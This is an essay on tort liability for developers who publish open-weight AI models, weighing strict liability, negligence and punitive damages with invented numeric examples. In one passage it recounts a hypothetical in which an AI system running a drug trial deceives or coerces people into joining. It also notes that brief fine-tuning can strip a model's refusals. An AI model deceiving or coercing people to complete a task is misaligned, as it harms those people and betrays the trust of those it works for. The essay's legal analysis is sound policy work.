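# Deterrence as the purpose of liability for dangerous open-weight AI releases

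## The objection that liability chills open releases, and the reply

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta has released its Llama models this way, and several Chinese developers do the same with theirs. Since at least 2023, lawyers, campaigners and legislators have disagreed over whether victims should be able to sue the developer when someone uses a released model to hurt people. Opponents of liability say that it will discourage developers from publishing weights. Some supporters agree, but reply that liability is meant to discourage the most dangerous releases, and that if it discourages harmless ones too, lawmakers have set it wrongly and should adjust it.

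### What a developer publishes, and what it gives up

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024) prints the first ten weights of one of the Llama 3 models, all small decimals such as 0.0005, and notes that the code needed to run them is under 300 lines long. Howard heads the AI laboratory Answer.AI and helped devise the training method behind today's language models. He explains that there is no technical way to restrict a release to a chosen group, because weights and code are ordinary files that anyone who has them can copy.

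The developer also can't stop anyone from fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves. Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outsiders fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the altered version gave quite different answers. Howard presents this as a benefit of openness, and for most readers outside China it probably is. But the same short procedure also removes a model's refusals to help with weapons or break-ins.

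The usual alternative to releasing the weights openly is for the developer to keep them on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the developer can then watch for suspicious requests, ask users to prove who they are, fix faults as they emerge, and suspend anyone who misuses the service. These protections are imperfect because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards, but the developer can respond to a new jailbreak soon after learning of it.

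Suppose a developer discovers, after publishing a model's weights, that the model encourages suicidal users to kill themselves. The developer can correct the next version, but it cannot access, monitor or switch off the copies already on other people's machines. Those copies can be numerous; Ben Brooks (2024) reports in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that users had downloaded Llama 3 more than eight million times in the preceding month. At release, the developer may also not know everything the model can do, because, as Ramakrishnan notes, people sometimes find the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities only afterward.

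People have good reasons to publish weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says that doing so lets less wealthy groups take part in AI research, reduces a few large companies' control of the market, and lets users run a model without sharing their data. Ramakrishnan adds that researchers who study the inner workings of models generally need the weights. He also describes arrangements in which trusted researchers get the weights and everyone else uses the model through a website.

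### The kinds of liability at issue

Under tort law, an injured person can sue the person responsible and recover money, called damages. Its most general form is negligence, under which a defendant pays only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

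Strict liability makes the defendant pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts reserve it for a short list of activities, such as blasting. Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the two tests they apply: the activity must be highly dangerous even when people do it with reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. (Shavell thinks the second test is a mistake and wants courts to drop it.)

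Products liability falls between the two. It holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. It is unclear whether it covers AI models, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it does, Ramakrishnan expects that it won't cover many open-weight releases, because it applies to commercial sale or distribution and developers often give weights away.

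A developer that publishes weights today already faces some legal risk, because it owes some duty of reasonable care, although nobody knows how far that duty extends to what strangers do with the model. Courts have kept such duties narrow elsewhere, holding, for instance, that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a valid license. The current dispute is over whether to extend or replace this uncertain duty, and most of the proposals that worry open-weight developers would make it stricter.

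### The objection

The best-known version of the objection came in 2024 from critics of SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models and let the state's attorney general enforce them. The bill did not create strict liability for damages, but the critics' arguments apply to any rule that attaches legal consequences to publication.

Howard's argument rests on a distinction between release, which is making weights and code available, and deployment, which is running a system that uses them. A list of numbers harms no one by sitting on a disk. Harm becomes possible when somebody connects the model to inputs and outputs and lets it affect something, so Howard would have legislators regulate deployment and leave release alone. He also thinks a duty to show that a model is safe before releasing it amounts to a prohibition, since no one can show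 that about a general-purpose tool that strangers will modify. In an earlier submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he applied the point to liability directly. Makers of word processors and web browsers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them, and if the law held them responsible, no one would make such tools "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". (Howard later added a note to the longer article: a California legislative committee had told him that the bill's original definitions were meant to cover systems all along, and that the trouble he had found came from a drafting error.)

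The distinction between release and deployment is accurate but incomplete, and Howard acknowledges that people can use weights to do harm. The distinction identifies who acts last but doesn't settle who could have prevented the injury. With published weights, the person who acts last may be a criminal running the model on a private computer. Howard concedes that rules on deployment cannot stop such a person from removing safeguards; they can only make certain conduct illegal, and much of that conduct is illegal already.

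Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, made a related complaint in a letter titled *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, writing that the bill's basic mistake was "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". According to Ramakrishnan, Ng made the same argument about liability in June 2024, saying that it should attach to specific products built to meet particular customers' needs and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse indefensible. The letter's second argument, about uncertainty, is harder to dismiss. A developer might adopt safeguards that it honestly considers reasonable, release a model, and face a jury several years later, when opinion has shifted. Ng predicted that some developers would hire lawyers and that others "will simply refrain from releasing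 cutting-edge AI products".

Brooks, who was then head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, was more concerned with the researchers, small firms and independent programmers who do not train large models but build on models that others publish. A developer cannot supervise them. Expecting it to trace what they do with a model, he wrote, is like expecting a paper company to monitor what its customers print. He predicted that vague standards and the threat of litigation would mean that "few, if any, developers choose to release open models", and that everyone downstream would then have to rent access from a handful of companies. He conceded that the duties might be less alarming if they covered only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. He objected mainly to rules that also cover diffuse economic losses, to which nearly any digital technology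 contributes in some way.

The objection combines two fears. The first is that developers will have to pay for harm, though publishing weights brings in too little money to cover it. The second is that developers cannot tell in advance what a court will demand, so they will be more cautious than the law requires. Ng's concern about juries is of the second kind, and it is largely a complaint about negligence, because under strict liability no jury has to decide what was reasonable. Strict liability would ease that concern but make the first fear worse.

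None of the three critics names a release that a developer withheld because of liability. This is understandable, since they were predicting the effects of a bill that was not yet law, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown. Some opponents of strict liability within the AI safety community have said that they know of no company that ever gave up an activity for fear of it. If they are right, both the chilling objection and the reply are much weaker, because both depend on liability changing developers' decisions.

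### The reply

The reply is much older than AI. In *Powell v Fall*, an English case of 1880, sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a neighboring farmer's hay. The court held that the engine's owner had to pay even if he had taken all reasonable care, and he lost his appeal. Lord Justice Bramwell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, reasoned that if the engine is profitable, its owner can afford to compensate the people whose hay it burns, but if its earnings will not cover the damage, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

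On this reasoning, the liability rule is not flawed just because it forces an engine off the road when its owner cannot pay for the fires it causes. The owner's accounts show that the engine did more harm than good, so nobody in government has to inspect it or decide how many engines the country needs.

The Legal Priorities Project, a research organization, applied a version of this reasoning to AI in testimony to US senators. In the *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) observed that liability does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law, and that such people seldom have the money to compensate their victims. Developers have more control over whether such people obtain a powerful system, and no company can get weights back once they are out. Arnold therefore asked Congress to "consider" strict liability for harm from the malicious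 use of stolen or openly published weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. The same statement called more firmly for strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Arnold treated theft and publication together because, if the law punished developers only for letting thieves take their weights, a developer worried about theft could escape liability by publishing them. He also acknowledged that open release is a major source of innovation and suggested two ways to calibrate liability to protect it. Congress could offer a safe harbor, which would shield a developer from liability if it met stated conditions, or it could confine strict liability to the largest developers.

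In online arguments about the California bill, one critic put the objection more bluntly, complaining that the bill would outlaw open models at a fairly modest level of capability. A defender replied that this would be a good outcome for any model that made mass-casualty weapons, or similarly grave harms, significantly easier to bring about, because people are responsible for the foreseeable harm their acts cause, including when they publish weights. Critics compared open models to chainsaws, whose makers need not prove that no buyer will misuse them, while defenders compared them to bazookas, which the law keeps off the open market because buyers might misuse them. Which comparison fits depends on the facts about the particular model, and the defenders' reply is much stronger for models that resemble bazookas.

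The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the most recent version in July 2026 as a model bill for US states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of that model or its derivatives. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill exempts universities, ordinary users and firms that only build on someone else's model. One of the bill's stated purposes is to align the cost of such harms "with the parties whose activity creates the risk", which is close to Bramwell's point about the hay.

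The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), presents liability mainly as an incentive to make models safe before release. That account fits a model offered through a website better than one whose weights are public. Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning and have not yet succeeded. Until they do, a developer with a dangerous model has few ways to reduce its potential liability. It can train a version without the dangerous ability or withhold the weights. The incentive therefore works largely by stopping open-weight releases, and supporters of the bill should acknowledge this.

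### How the reply differs from a ban

Someone can accept this reply without wanting to ban open-weight releases. Under a ban, officials or lawmakers decide which models people may publish, regardless of how confident the developer is, whereas liability leaves the decision to the developer, who pays if it turns out to be wrong. A developer that considers its model harmless can publish it without first having to prove this, which Howard thought was impossible to do. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not prohibit publishing weights, although it does let a state attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

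In practice, a developer that expects ruinous damages may see little difference between liability and a ban. Brooks warned that a law can restrict open release indirectly without attracting the scrutiny that an explicit restriction would. Defenders of liability therefore have to show that it would let most low-risk releases go ahead. If it would stop them all, they are in effect proposing a ban and should have to defend it as one.

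### The premises

Some vocabulary makes the argument easier to state. The expected harm of a release is the size of each harm it might cause, multiplied by its probability and added up. Intended deterrence occurs when liability stops a release whose expected harm exceeds its total benefit to everyone. Collateral chilling occurs when liability stops a release whose total benefit exceeds its expected harm. The reply then runs as follows:

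1. Some open-weight releases impose expected harm on third parties, people who neither made the model nor chose to use it.
2. Liability makes developers count that harm when they decide whether to release.
3. The releases that liability stops are mainly the dangerous ones, so most of its effect is intended deterrence.
4. Where liability stops other releases by mistake, lawmakers can correct the mistake without giving up the deterrence.

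If all four hold, a drop in open-weight releases is not in itself a reason to reject liability. But each can fail separately, so each needs testing.

The first is less obvious than it looks, because what counts is the harm a release adds, and that may be small if similar models are already available to anyone who wants them. The second requires that courts can trace an injury to a particular model and that the developer can pay for it. If potential damages already far exceed a company's assets, it has little reason to care whether they grow. The third relies on Bramwell's assumption that the owner's reward fairly measures what the engine was worth. A developer that gives its weights away collects very little of their value, so liability might lead it to abandon a release that would do far more good than harm.

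The fourth premise is the one defenders of the reply tend to assume rather than argue for. A mistake has to be noticed before it can be corrected, and liability that is too strong is harder to notice than liability that is too weak. Weak liability leaves victims, but when strong liability leads a developer to quietly decide not to publish a model, the people who would have used it never learn that it existed.

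## How liability puts a price on releasing a model

The owner of the traction engine had to pay for the burnt hay, so he had a reason to consider whether the engine was worth running. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies the idea to advanced AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). On this view, the central problem is that developers create risks they do not bear, and the textbook remedy is to make them pay.

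A tax could do that too. Weil thinks a tax suits carbon dioxide because emissions are easy to measure, but no one can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, by contrast, nobody can say in advance how much danger a given model adds, but after an injury a court has a better chance of working out which system was involved, though published weights make this harder. Liability therefore sets the price after an injury, so it affects a developer's decision only through what the developer expects to pay.

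### When a developer publishes, and when it should

Four quantities are enough to state the argument. Each compares publishing the weights with keeping them private.

- *v* is what the developer gains by publishing, after its own costs. It might include sales of related services, free improvements from outsiders, or an easier time hiring.
- *e* is the external benefit, which goes to everyone else and earns the developer nothing.
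- *h* is the expected harm to third parties.
- *L* is what the developer expects to pay in damages.

A developer that cares only about its own accounts publishes if *v* > *L*. Society as a whole gains from the release if *v* + *e* > *h*. Since the developer's condition contains neither *e* nor *h*, the developer can easily make the wrong decision. The two conditions together give four possible outcomes, three of which have names:

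- Intended deterrence: *v* < *L* and *v* + *e* < *h*. The developer rightly withholds the model.
- Collateral chilling: *v* < *L* and *v* + *e* > *h*. The developer withholds a model that it should have published.
- Under-deterrence: *v* > *L* and *v* + *e* < *h*. The developer publishes a model that does more harm than good.

In the remaining case, the developer publishes and society gains.

Society's condition can also be written *v* > *h* − *e*. The developer's decision is therefore right for every value of *v* only when *L* equals *h* − *e*. If *L* is higher, some developers will withhold models they should have published, and if it is lower, some will publish models they should have withheld. Defenders of liability who describe chilling as a calibration error need *L* to be set at *h* − *e*.

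### Three invented releases

The numbers below are made up, except that the odds and size of the hazardous model's catastrophe come from one of Weil's own hypotheticals.

| Release | *v* | *e* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $5 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| General model | $50 million | $400 million | $100 million (a 5% chance of $2 billion) |
| Hazardous model | $200 million | $500 million | $2 billion (a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion) |

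The small model runs on a laptop and might help with petty fraud. The general model is a capable all-purpose system that criminals could use in one large cyberattack. The hazardous model could help a small group cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

If *e* is zero and every victim sues, wins and receives full compensation, then under strict liability *L* equals *h*, and both conditions reduce to *v* > *h*. The developer makes the same comparison that society would, so neither chilling nor under-deterrence can occur. It publishes the small model, which gains it $5 million against $1 million in expected damages. On these assumptions, it rightly withholds the general model, which would lose it a net $50 million, and the hazardous model, which would lose it a net $1.8 billion.

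Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has defended this reply to the objection that strict liability discourages useful activities, and he applies it to dangerous activities in general. In his 2018 article on uncommon activities, he argues that if someone cuts back because the activity can't pay for the harm it does, the activity was not worth conducting at its old level. Such reductions are "virtues of strict liability, not demerits". Weil likewise writes that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. Both claims hold in the example because *e* is zero. The general model has $400 million of external benefit that has not yet been counted, and counting it will reverse the conclusion.

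The developer also has to estimate the risk, because it must decide before any harm has occurred. For the hazardous model, a rough estimate is enough. Publishing is profitable only if the developer puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, and the true figure is one in 500. The developer could underestimate the danger almost tenfold and still correctly decide not to publish. The general model leaves much less room for error. Its break-even probability is 2.5 percent, so a developer that thought the attack slightly less than half as likely as it really was would publish. Liability is therefore most reliable when the true risk of a release is far above the break-even probability.

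Open-weight releases also differ from most of the examples that economists use, in which liability works gradually. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines taxi drivers who must pay for the pedestrians they injure. They raise their fares by the expected cost of the injuries, and passengers take somewhat fewer rides. Weil expects something similar from AI companies, which can pass their costs on to customers. But a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise, and it can't reduce the number of copies in circulation after publication. It can only choose whether to publish, so a modest error in *L* may make no difference or may reverse the decision.

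### Care and activity level

The result can change completely under negligence, where the developer pays only if it was careless.

Shavell's 1980 article distinguishes two ways people can reduce the risk they impose on others. They can take more care, for example by driving slowly, or they can lower their activity level, by driving less or not at all. A negligence rule gives drivers a good reason to be careful. But a careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing, so he has no financial reason to consider whether the trip was worth the danger.

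Shavell's later work gives a numerical example. Suppose that driving carefully costs the driver $50 in effort and that a careful trip still causes $70 of expected harm to other people. The trip's full cost is $120, so it should not happen if it is worth only $80 to the driver. Strict liability prevents the trip because the driver bears the full cost. Under negligence, a careful driver isn't liable for the harm, so the driver compares $80 with $50 and takes the trip, and society loses $40.

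A strictly liable driver keeps making trips until the next one is worth no more than the cost of care plus the expected harm. A careful driver under negligence doesn't pay for the harm, so he weighs each trip against the cost of care alone and makes too many. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) proves this for any activity whose benefits grow more slowly the more people do it. The excess activity matters more when more expected harm remains despite reasonable care.

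Much of the risk remains when weights are published, because strangers can strip out a model's refusals, and testing lowers *h* only if the developer responds to a bad result by changing the model or withholding it. If courts examined only the quality of the testing and the safeguards, a diligent developer would expect to pay nothing for harm caused by the hazardous model. *L* would be zero and *v* would be $200 million, so the developer would publish it.

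So the reply depends on liability applying to the decision to release. If liability depends only on how carefully a developer prepared its model, it may improve the preparation, but it will not discourage the most dangerous releases, so there is no intended deterrence to defend.

Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less financial reason to protect themselves. Shavell thinks the choice between the rules depends partly on whose behavior the law most needs to control. He uses this to explain why courts have long applied strict liability to blasting and keeping wild animals, distinctive activities that endanger people going about their ordinary lives. Releasing a hazardous model fits that description well, since an ordinary person can do little to avoid an engineered disease. Cyberattacks are a less clear case because a company can patch its software, and strict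 liability might make it a little less diligent about doing so. However, a court can reduce or refuse damages to a victim who was plainly careless.

Shavell argues that courts generally leave activity levels out of reasonable care because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or even to find out how many that person had driven. He expects courts to consider activity levels where the right level is obvious, and gives the doctrine of "coming to the nuisance" as an example where they seem to do so. The doctrine counts against people who move next door to a nuisance and then sue over it.

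A court can easily establish what happened when a company released a model, because the release is a single decision made on a known date, and the company probably kept records of its deliberations. Deciding whether the release was worth its risks is much harder, because somebody has to estimate the chance of a disaster that may have no precedent.

### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release

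Weil thinks negligence law largely fails to cover the decision to release a model. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver in an SUV who runs somebody over. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI carries out all the standard tests before a release, and someone then jailbreaks the model and uses it to run an enormous scam, the company will probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

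Weil developed the point in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Some failures come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A plaintiff in such a case can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil meant the argument to cover both open and closed models, but it is especially strong for open weights, because no known precaution stops a determined stranger from retraining them.

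Weil proposes treating the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Developers would be strictly liable for foreseeable harm arising from whatever makes the activity dangerous. Renee Henson (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, because AI developers admit they do not know what their own technology can do.

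Weil also thinks strict liability would produce better safety research. A developer facing a negligence suit only needs to have adopted established safeguards, while a strictly liable developer saves money whenever it discovers a new one. Shavell made the same point in 1980 about safety research in general. It is a good argument for strict liability, but it will matter less for open weights until somebody finds a safeguard that survives retraining.

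Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's account of the law. If a developer publishes a model despite a large remaining danger, we can say that it releases too much, which sounds like an activity level, or that it releases carelessly, which sounds like a lack of care. He finds the second description more natural, and in any case he thinks courts can find an entire activity negligent. He cites *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball struck out of a ground. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company's duty of care ranges from warning about a drug's dangers to keeping it off the market.

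Ramakrishnan notes that California's standard instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention activity levels. He also observes that society is used to tolerating the ordinary risks of driving, but not the release of dangerous AI. He found no case in which an AI company sued over a model's dangerous behavior had argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a company would risk punitive damages if it admitted that it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer.

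He is right that nothing in negligence law prevents a court from reviewing the decision to release. But the cases he cites help less with open weights than they first appear to. The cricket club won *Bolton v Stone* because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. In *Lance v Wyeth* the court wrote of drugs "too harmful to be used by anyone", which is not the usual problem with an open-weight model. Most people who downloaded the hazardous model would do something harmless or useful with it. Unlike such a drug, which injures the patients who take it, the model would injure strangers through the acts of a few criminals.

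The lawsuits he mentions are similarly limited, because they concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged their own users' suicides or delusions, on services that the companies controlled. Courts have been more reluctant to impose liability when the danger comes from criminals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a summary of tort law that judges often follow, notes that a court may have reason to find no duty of care when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims. So Weil overstates the obstacle, but a developer considering releasing a model today could reasonably hope to avoid paying damages.

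Weil's proposal also faces obstacles, at least in court. American judges have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In gun cases, for example, they have said that the danger lies in improper use, not in the sale. The requirement that the activity be uncommon will also become harder to meet as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. Shavell examined a wide range of other countries and found this requirement in none of them. A legislature can override both rules, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would, but it would still face the difficulty of defining the dangerous activity.

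### The hazardous model under each rule

Let *q* be the probability that, if the harm occurs, a court finds the release negligent and makes the developer pay. Under a negligence rule, *L* = *q* × *h*.

If Weil is right about the law and the developer has taken the standard precautions, *q* is close to zero. The developer therefore publishes the hazardous model, keeps its $200 million, and leaves other people with $2 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer is liable whether or not it was at fault, so it faces the full $2 billion and withholds the model.

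If Ramakrishnan is right, the result depends on *q*, the probability that courts would do what he says they can do. The developer withholds the hazardous model if *q* times $2 billion exceeds $200 million, which happens when *q* is above 10 percent. Even a developer that expected to win nearly nine cases out of ten would keep the weights private. Jurors seem unlikely to side with the developer that often after a trillion-dollar disaster.

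The greater danger is that the case never gets to a jury. A ruling that developers owe no duty to the victims of criminal misuse would reduce *q* to zero for every developer in the state. A developer that expects such a ruling will act as though Weil were right. For the most dangerous releases, the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less than whether judges allow negligence claims over misuse to proceed. A statute that allowed these claims would achieve much of what Weil wants, even if it still required proof of fault.

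The two rules differ more on the general model. Under strict liability, the developer withholds it because the $100 million in expected damages exceeds the developer's $50 million gain. Under negligence, the developer withholds it only if *q* is above 50 percent, and a court might well consider the release reasonable. This is a drawback of negligence while *e* is zero, but it will become an advantage once *e* is added back, which is a large part of why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence.

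The figures here are all based on a developer that can pay a trillion dollars. No developer can, so Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases where a catastrophe had been a real possibility.

### Strict liability for all AI harm

Several legal scholars argued in 2026 against making developers strictly liable for everything their models do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft even though the model only taught someone to code, and he doubts that any court would accept this.

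In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) gives three reasons against such a rule. First, the risks of AI activities vary too much, since a treadmill that uses AI doesn't pose the same risk as a demolition robot. Second, courts have long used negligence and products liability to handle new technology. Third, no existing theory of tort law can justify one system for injuries involving AI and another for all other injuries.

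These are good reasons not to apply strict liability to the small model, but much weaker reasons not to apply it to the hazardous one. Shavell recommends strict liability only where an activity remains dangerous after people take reasonable care, because otherwise there is little risk left for it to reduce. A rule limited to such cases treats AI like dynamite, and so largely avoids Henderson's complaint about a divided system. Henderson also accepts that legislation specific to the field is the right tool where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. This concession is enough to answer the chilling objection, provided the legislation affects the decision to release.

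*Untangling AI Liability* (Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, 2026) also favors different approaches for different uses of AI. It calls whether tort law can treat those uses differently a critical question, since from a distance all the cases seem to concern the same subject. This is harder for open weights, because the same weights can end up in a treadmill, a demolition robot and a criminal's laptop, and the developer makes only one decision to release them.

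Kyle Logue (2026) argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that courts and legislatures should look at the risk that remains after reasonable care. Logue would decide whether a business should pay for that risk regardless of fault based on the kind of risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not apply such liability to AI financial advisors, because a market crash hurts all their clients at once and no insurer can cover the losses.

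These considerations conflict in the case of the hazardous model. Only the developer can prevent the release, which is a strong reason to make it pay for the harm. But a trillion-dollar catastrophe would hurt a great many people at once, and no insurer could cover their losses.

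## Harms too large for a developer to pay

A court can order a company to pay a trillion dollars, but it can't collect more than the company owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. Once the damages exceed its assets, it loses everything it has and pays nothing for any further harm.

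Until now, the developer of the three invented releases could pay any award. Suppose instead that it owns $5 billion. It can still pay for the general model's $2 billion cyberattack, so it still expects to lose $100 million in damages and withholds that model. But if the hazardous model causes its trillion-dollar catastrophe, the developer can pay only $5 billion. At a probability of 0.2 percent, its expected payment is $10 million, which is less than the $200 million it gains from the release, so it publishes the hazardous model.

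Defenders of liability say that it mainly serves to prevent dangerous releases. In this example, strict liability stops the release of the general model, which has $100 million of expected harm, but not the hazardous model, which has $2 billion. This is because the developer expects to pay for all of the expected harm from the general model but only 0.5% of the expected harm from the hazardous one.

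A richer company would decide differently, because expected payments on the hazardous model reach $200 million once the developer has $100 billion to lose. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while investors valued Mistral, a French startup that publishes weights, at about $6 billion. On these numbers, a company of Meta's size would keep the hazardous model private, while one of Mistral's size would publish it. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

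Courts must also be able to reach the developer's money. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) warns that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occurred. This matters for open weights because several of the companies that publish them are Chinese, and anyone in another country can download the files. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but the United States and China seem unlikely to sign one soon.

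Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the AI industry's main problem. He thinks the largest companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he believes commercial insurers could cover, though many startups probably couldn't. But he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because they are racing for a market they consider enormously important. He adds that the simple model ignores the future profits a company gives up when it goes bankrupt.

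We can account for the lost profits by including them in the $5 billion. The point about motives is more serious and is a problem for the whole reply, because if founders care that little about losing money, larger damages won't deter them either. A $20 billion test also doesn't show what happens with a trillion-dollar harm, which exceeds the net assets of every company Trout lists.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

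In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) accepts that no court can collect for the worst harms and proposes collecting earlier, in smaller cases that the developer can pay for. When a model causes a limited injury that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the plaintiff, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked and happened to avoid.

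Weil's example is an AI system running a drug trial. It can't find enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. If releasing the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, its developer would owe a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread over all the cases of this kind. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

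punitive damages = *N* × (*C*P / *C*T) × (*E*P / *E*A)

- *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could make the developer pay. The jury estimates it from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the model.
- *C*P is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and *C*T is the total payable harm that the release could be expected to cause.
- *E*P is an elasticity. It measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. *E*A is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

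If precautions that halve the smaller harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2, and punitive damages per dollar of injury are a fifth as large. For the hazardous model, the elasticity would be high for a deliberately started outbreak that doctors contained and near zero for a fake invoice written with the same model.

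For example, the hazardous model might have a 10 percent chance of causing such an outbreak, with $100 million of harm, in addition to its 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected harm is $2 billion, of which the developer already expects to pay $10 million, so *N* is $1.99 billion. The plaintiffs suffered $100 million of harm, ten times the expected payable harm, so *C*P / *C*T is 10. Because there is only one kind of smaller harm, the elasticities cancel out, and the punitive damages are $19.9 billion. *N* is multiplied by ten because nine times out of ten the developer takes the same risk, no outbreak happens, and it pays nothing.

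The developer can't pay $19.9 billion either, but its chance of losing its $5 billion is now 10 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

| Rule for the $100 million outbreak | Developer pays if it happens | Expected payments, including the catastrophe | Decision (gain: $200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $100 million | about $20 million | publishes |
| Punitive damages of up to nine times compensation | $1 billion | about $110 million | publishes |
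| Punitive damages without a limit | $5 billion | about $510 million | withholds |

Unlimited punitive damages reverse the decision even though the developer still expects to pay only about a quarter of the harm. Any punitive award over $1.8 billion would deter the developer, so jurors could underestimate the catastrophic risk about elevenfold and still award enough. Weil argued in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that jurors needn't be precise as long as their errors don't lean consistently in one direction.

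This is less reassuring for the small model, whose developer gains $5 million from publishing. If jurors wrongly believed that the model had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, *N* would be $10 million, and a developer that foresaw their mistake would withhold a harmless model. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risks differ by far more than one in 100,000. Weil responds, in an essay for the research institute LawAI, that every program for reducing AI risk has to rest on some estimate of the risk. That is true, but most programs don't leave the estimate to a jury that has just heard from the victims.

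Weil hopes that technical researchers will supply better estimates. For each route to disaster, they would test whether the model is capable of it and then estimate how likely it is to happen. Adding up these estimates would give a minimum figure for *N*. With open weights, the likelihood depends in large part on what strangers will attempt, which no test of the model can reveal.

The formula also assumes that developers will withdraw a system after its first serious failure, so that a court can total the harm it did. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so other people would still have the hazardous model after the outbreak, and the harm the developer must pay for would keep growing while the first plaintiffs were in court.

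### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil wants them to be available without either. That requirement may be less of an obstacle for the worst releases, because a company that knowingly published a model with a one-in-500 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster might well count as reckless. A legislature could also drop the requirement.

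The constitutional limit on punitive damages would still apply. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, which Utah's highest court had approved. The Court declined to set a fixed maximum but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The nine-to-one row in the table is based on that ruling. At that ratio the developer publishes, and deterring it would take a ratio of more than eighteen to one.

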